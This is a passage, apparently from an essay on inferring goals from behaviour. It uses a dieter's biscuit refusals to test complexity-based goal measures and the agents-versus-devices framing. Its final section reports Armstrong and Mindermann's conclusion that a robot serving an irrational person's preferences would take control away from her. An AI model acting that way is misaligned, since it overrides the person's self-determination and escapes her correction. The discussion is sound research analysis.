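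We can test this on the degenerate pairs using Ann's thirty daytime refusals and thirty night-time biscuits, with a random policy that tosses a coin for each of the sixty choices. We compare Ann with a steadier dieter who refuses 54 biscuits and gives in on six scattered occasions. The goal lengths are invented.

| Supposed goal | Steadier dieter | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since everything scores 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
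| Refusing biscuits | 34.3 − 10 = 24.3 | 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 |
| Eating biscuits | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 |
| Doing exactly what she does | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 − 15 = 45 |
| Doing the opposite of what she does | 0 − 40 = −40 | 0 − 15 = −15 |

The measure works well for the steadier dieter. The zero reward scores zero because every policy does equally well on it. The doubly negated pair also scores zero, because it rewards the opposite of what she does, and every random policy does at least as well as hers at that. The goal of refusing scores 34 bits higher than the goal of eating, although the two are equally long. Measures based only on program length and computation time cannot separate a reward from its negation in this way.

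The greedy pair's reward function is harder to beat. It treats the six lapses as wanted, so it gets the full 60 bits, but it has to specify which six of the sixty choices they were. That takes about 26 bits, almost exactly what the goal of refusing loses because of the lapses. The goal of refusing wins by only about 4 bits, mostly because the greedy reward function needs extra instructions.

For Ann herself, the wrong goal gets the highest score. Her lapses all come at night, so a reward function can include them with very little added complexity, and "refuse by day, eat at night" scores 45. The goal of refusing scores below zero because she achieves it only half the time. Under this measure, scattered lapses therefore count as mistakes and regular ones as preferences, which is the same error that noisy rationality leads to. The measure rests on the assumption that people do better than chance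 at getting what they want, which is false of a dieter who fails every evening.

The result also depends on what counts as a random policy. Someone who lies still eats no biscuits, so if most random policies consist of lying still, Ann gets no credit for refusing biscuits, however hard she has to struggle to do it.

Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) considers whether to attribute goals to a system at all. It describes a system either as a *device*, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which pursues a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description based on the system's behaviour. The indifferent pair is in effect a device with a reward of zero.

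A goal can describe behaviour in fewer bits than a list of habits when it explains many different actions. Suppose Ann avoids biscuits in twenty ways, such as giving the tin to a neighbour and crossing the road before the bakery. If each habit takes 10 bits to describe, the list takes 200. The goal of avoiding biscuits might take 10 bits and a planner that works out the actions another 100, for a total of 110, which is 90 fewer than the list.

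However, a device's rule could contain the same planner and the same goal, which would make it only a few instructions longer than the agent description. The comparison gives strong evidence of goals only if we forbid devices from containing planners or leave the planner out of the agent description's length. Either choice assumes a view about which things have wants. This approach does exclude the negated pair, in which the agent works against its goal, because it defines an agent as something that pursues its goal.

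### Acting on the answer

Most of these methods let an observer conclude that Ann makes mistakes, and a helper might act on that conclusion in ways she would hate. Suppose she truly wants to refuse biscuits, and on ten evenings she refuses seven and eats three. If each refusal scores 1 and each biscuit eaten scores −1, her total is 4. A helper who could turn her into someone who always refuses would raise it to 10. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

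Armstrong and Mindermann also try to define when a helper has overridden somebody's preferences. Under their definition, the helper does this by putting a person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. Brain surgery that made Ann crave biscuits would count, but surgery that made her refuse them all would not. Leaving her weakness alone could also count, since the definition has no natural default to compare with. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. A reward function could give weight to Ann's making up her own mind, but her record with the biscuits doesn't show how much weight to give it.
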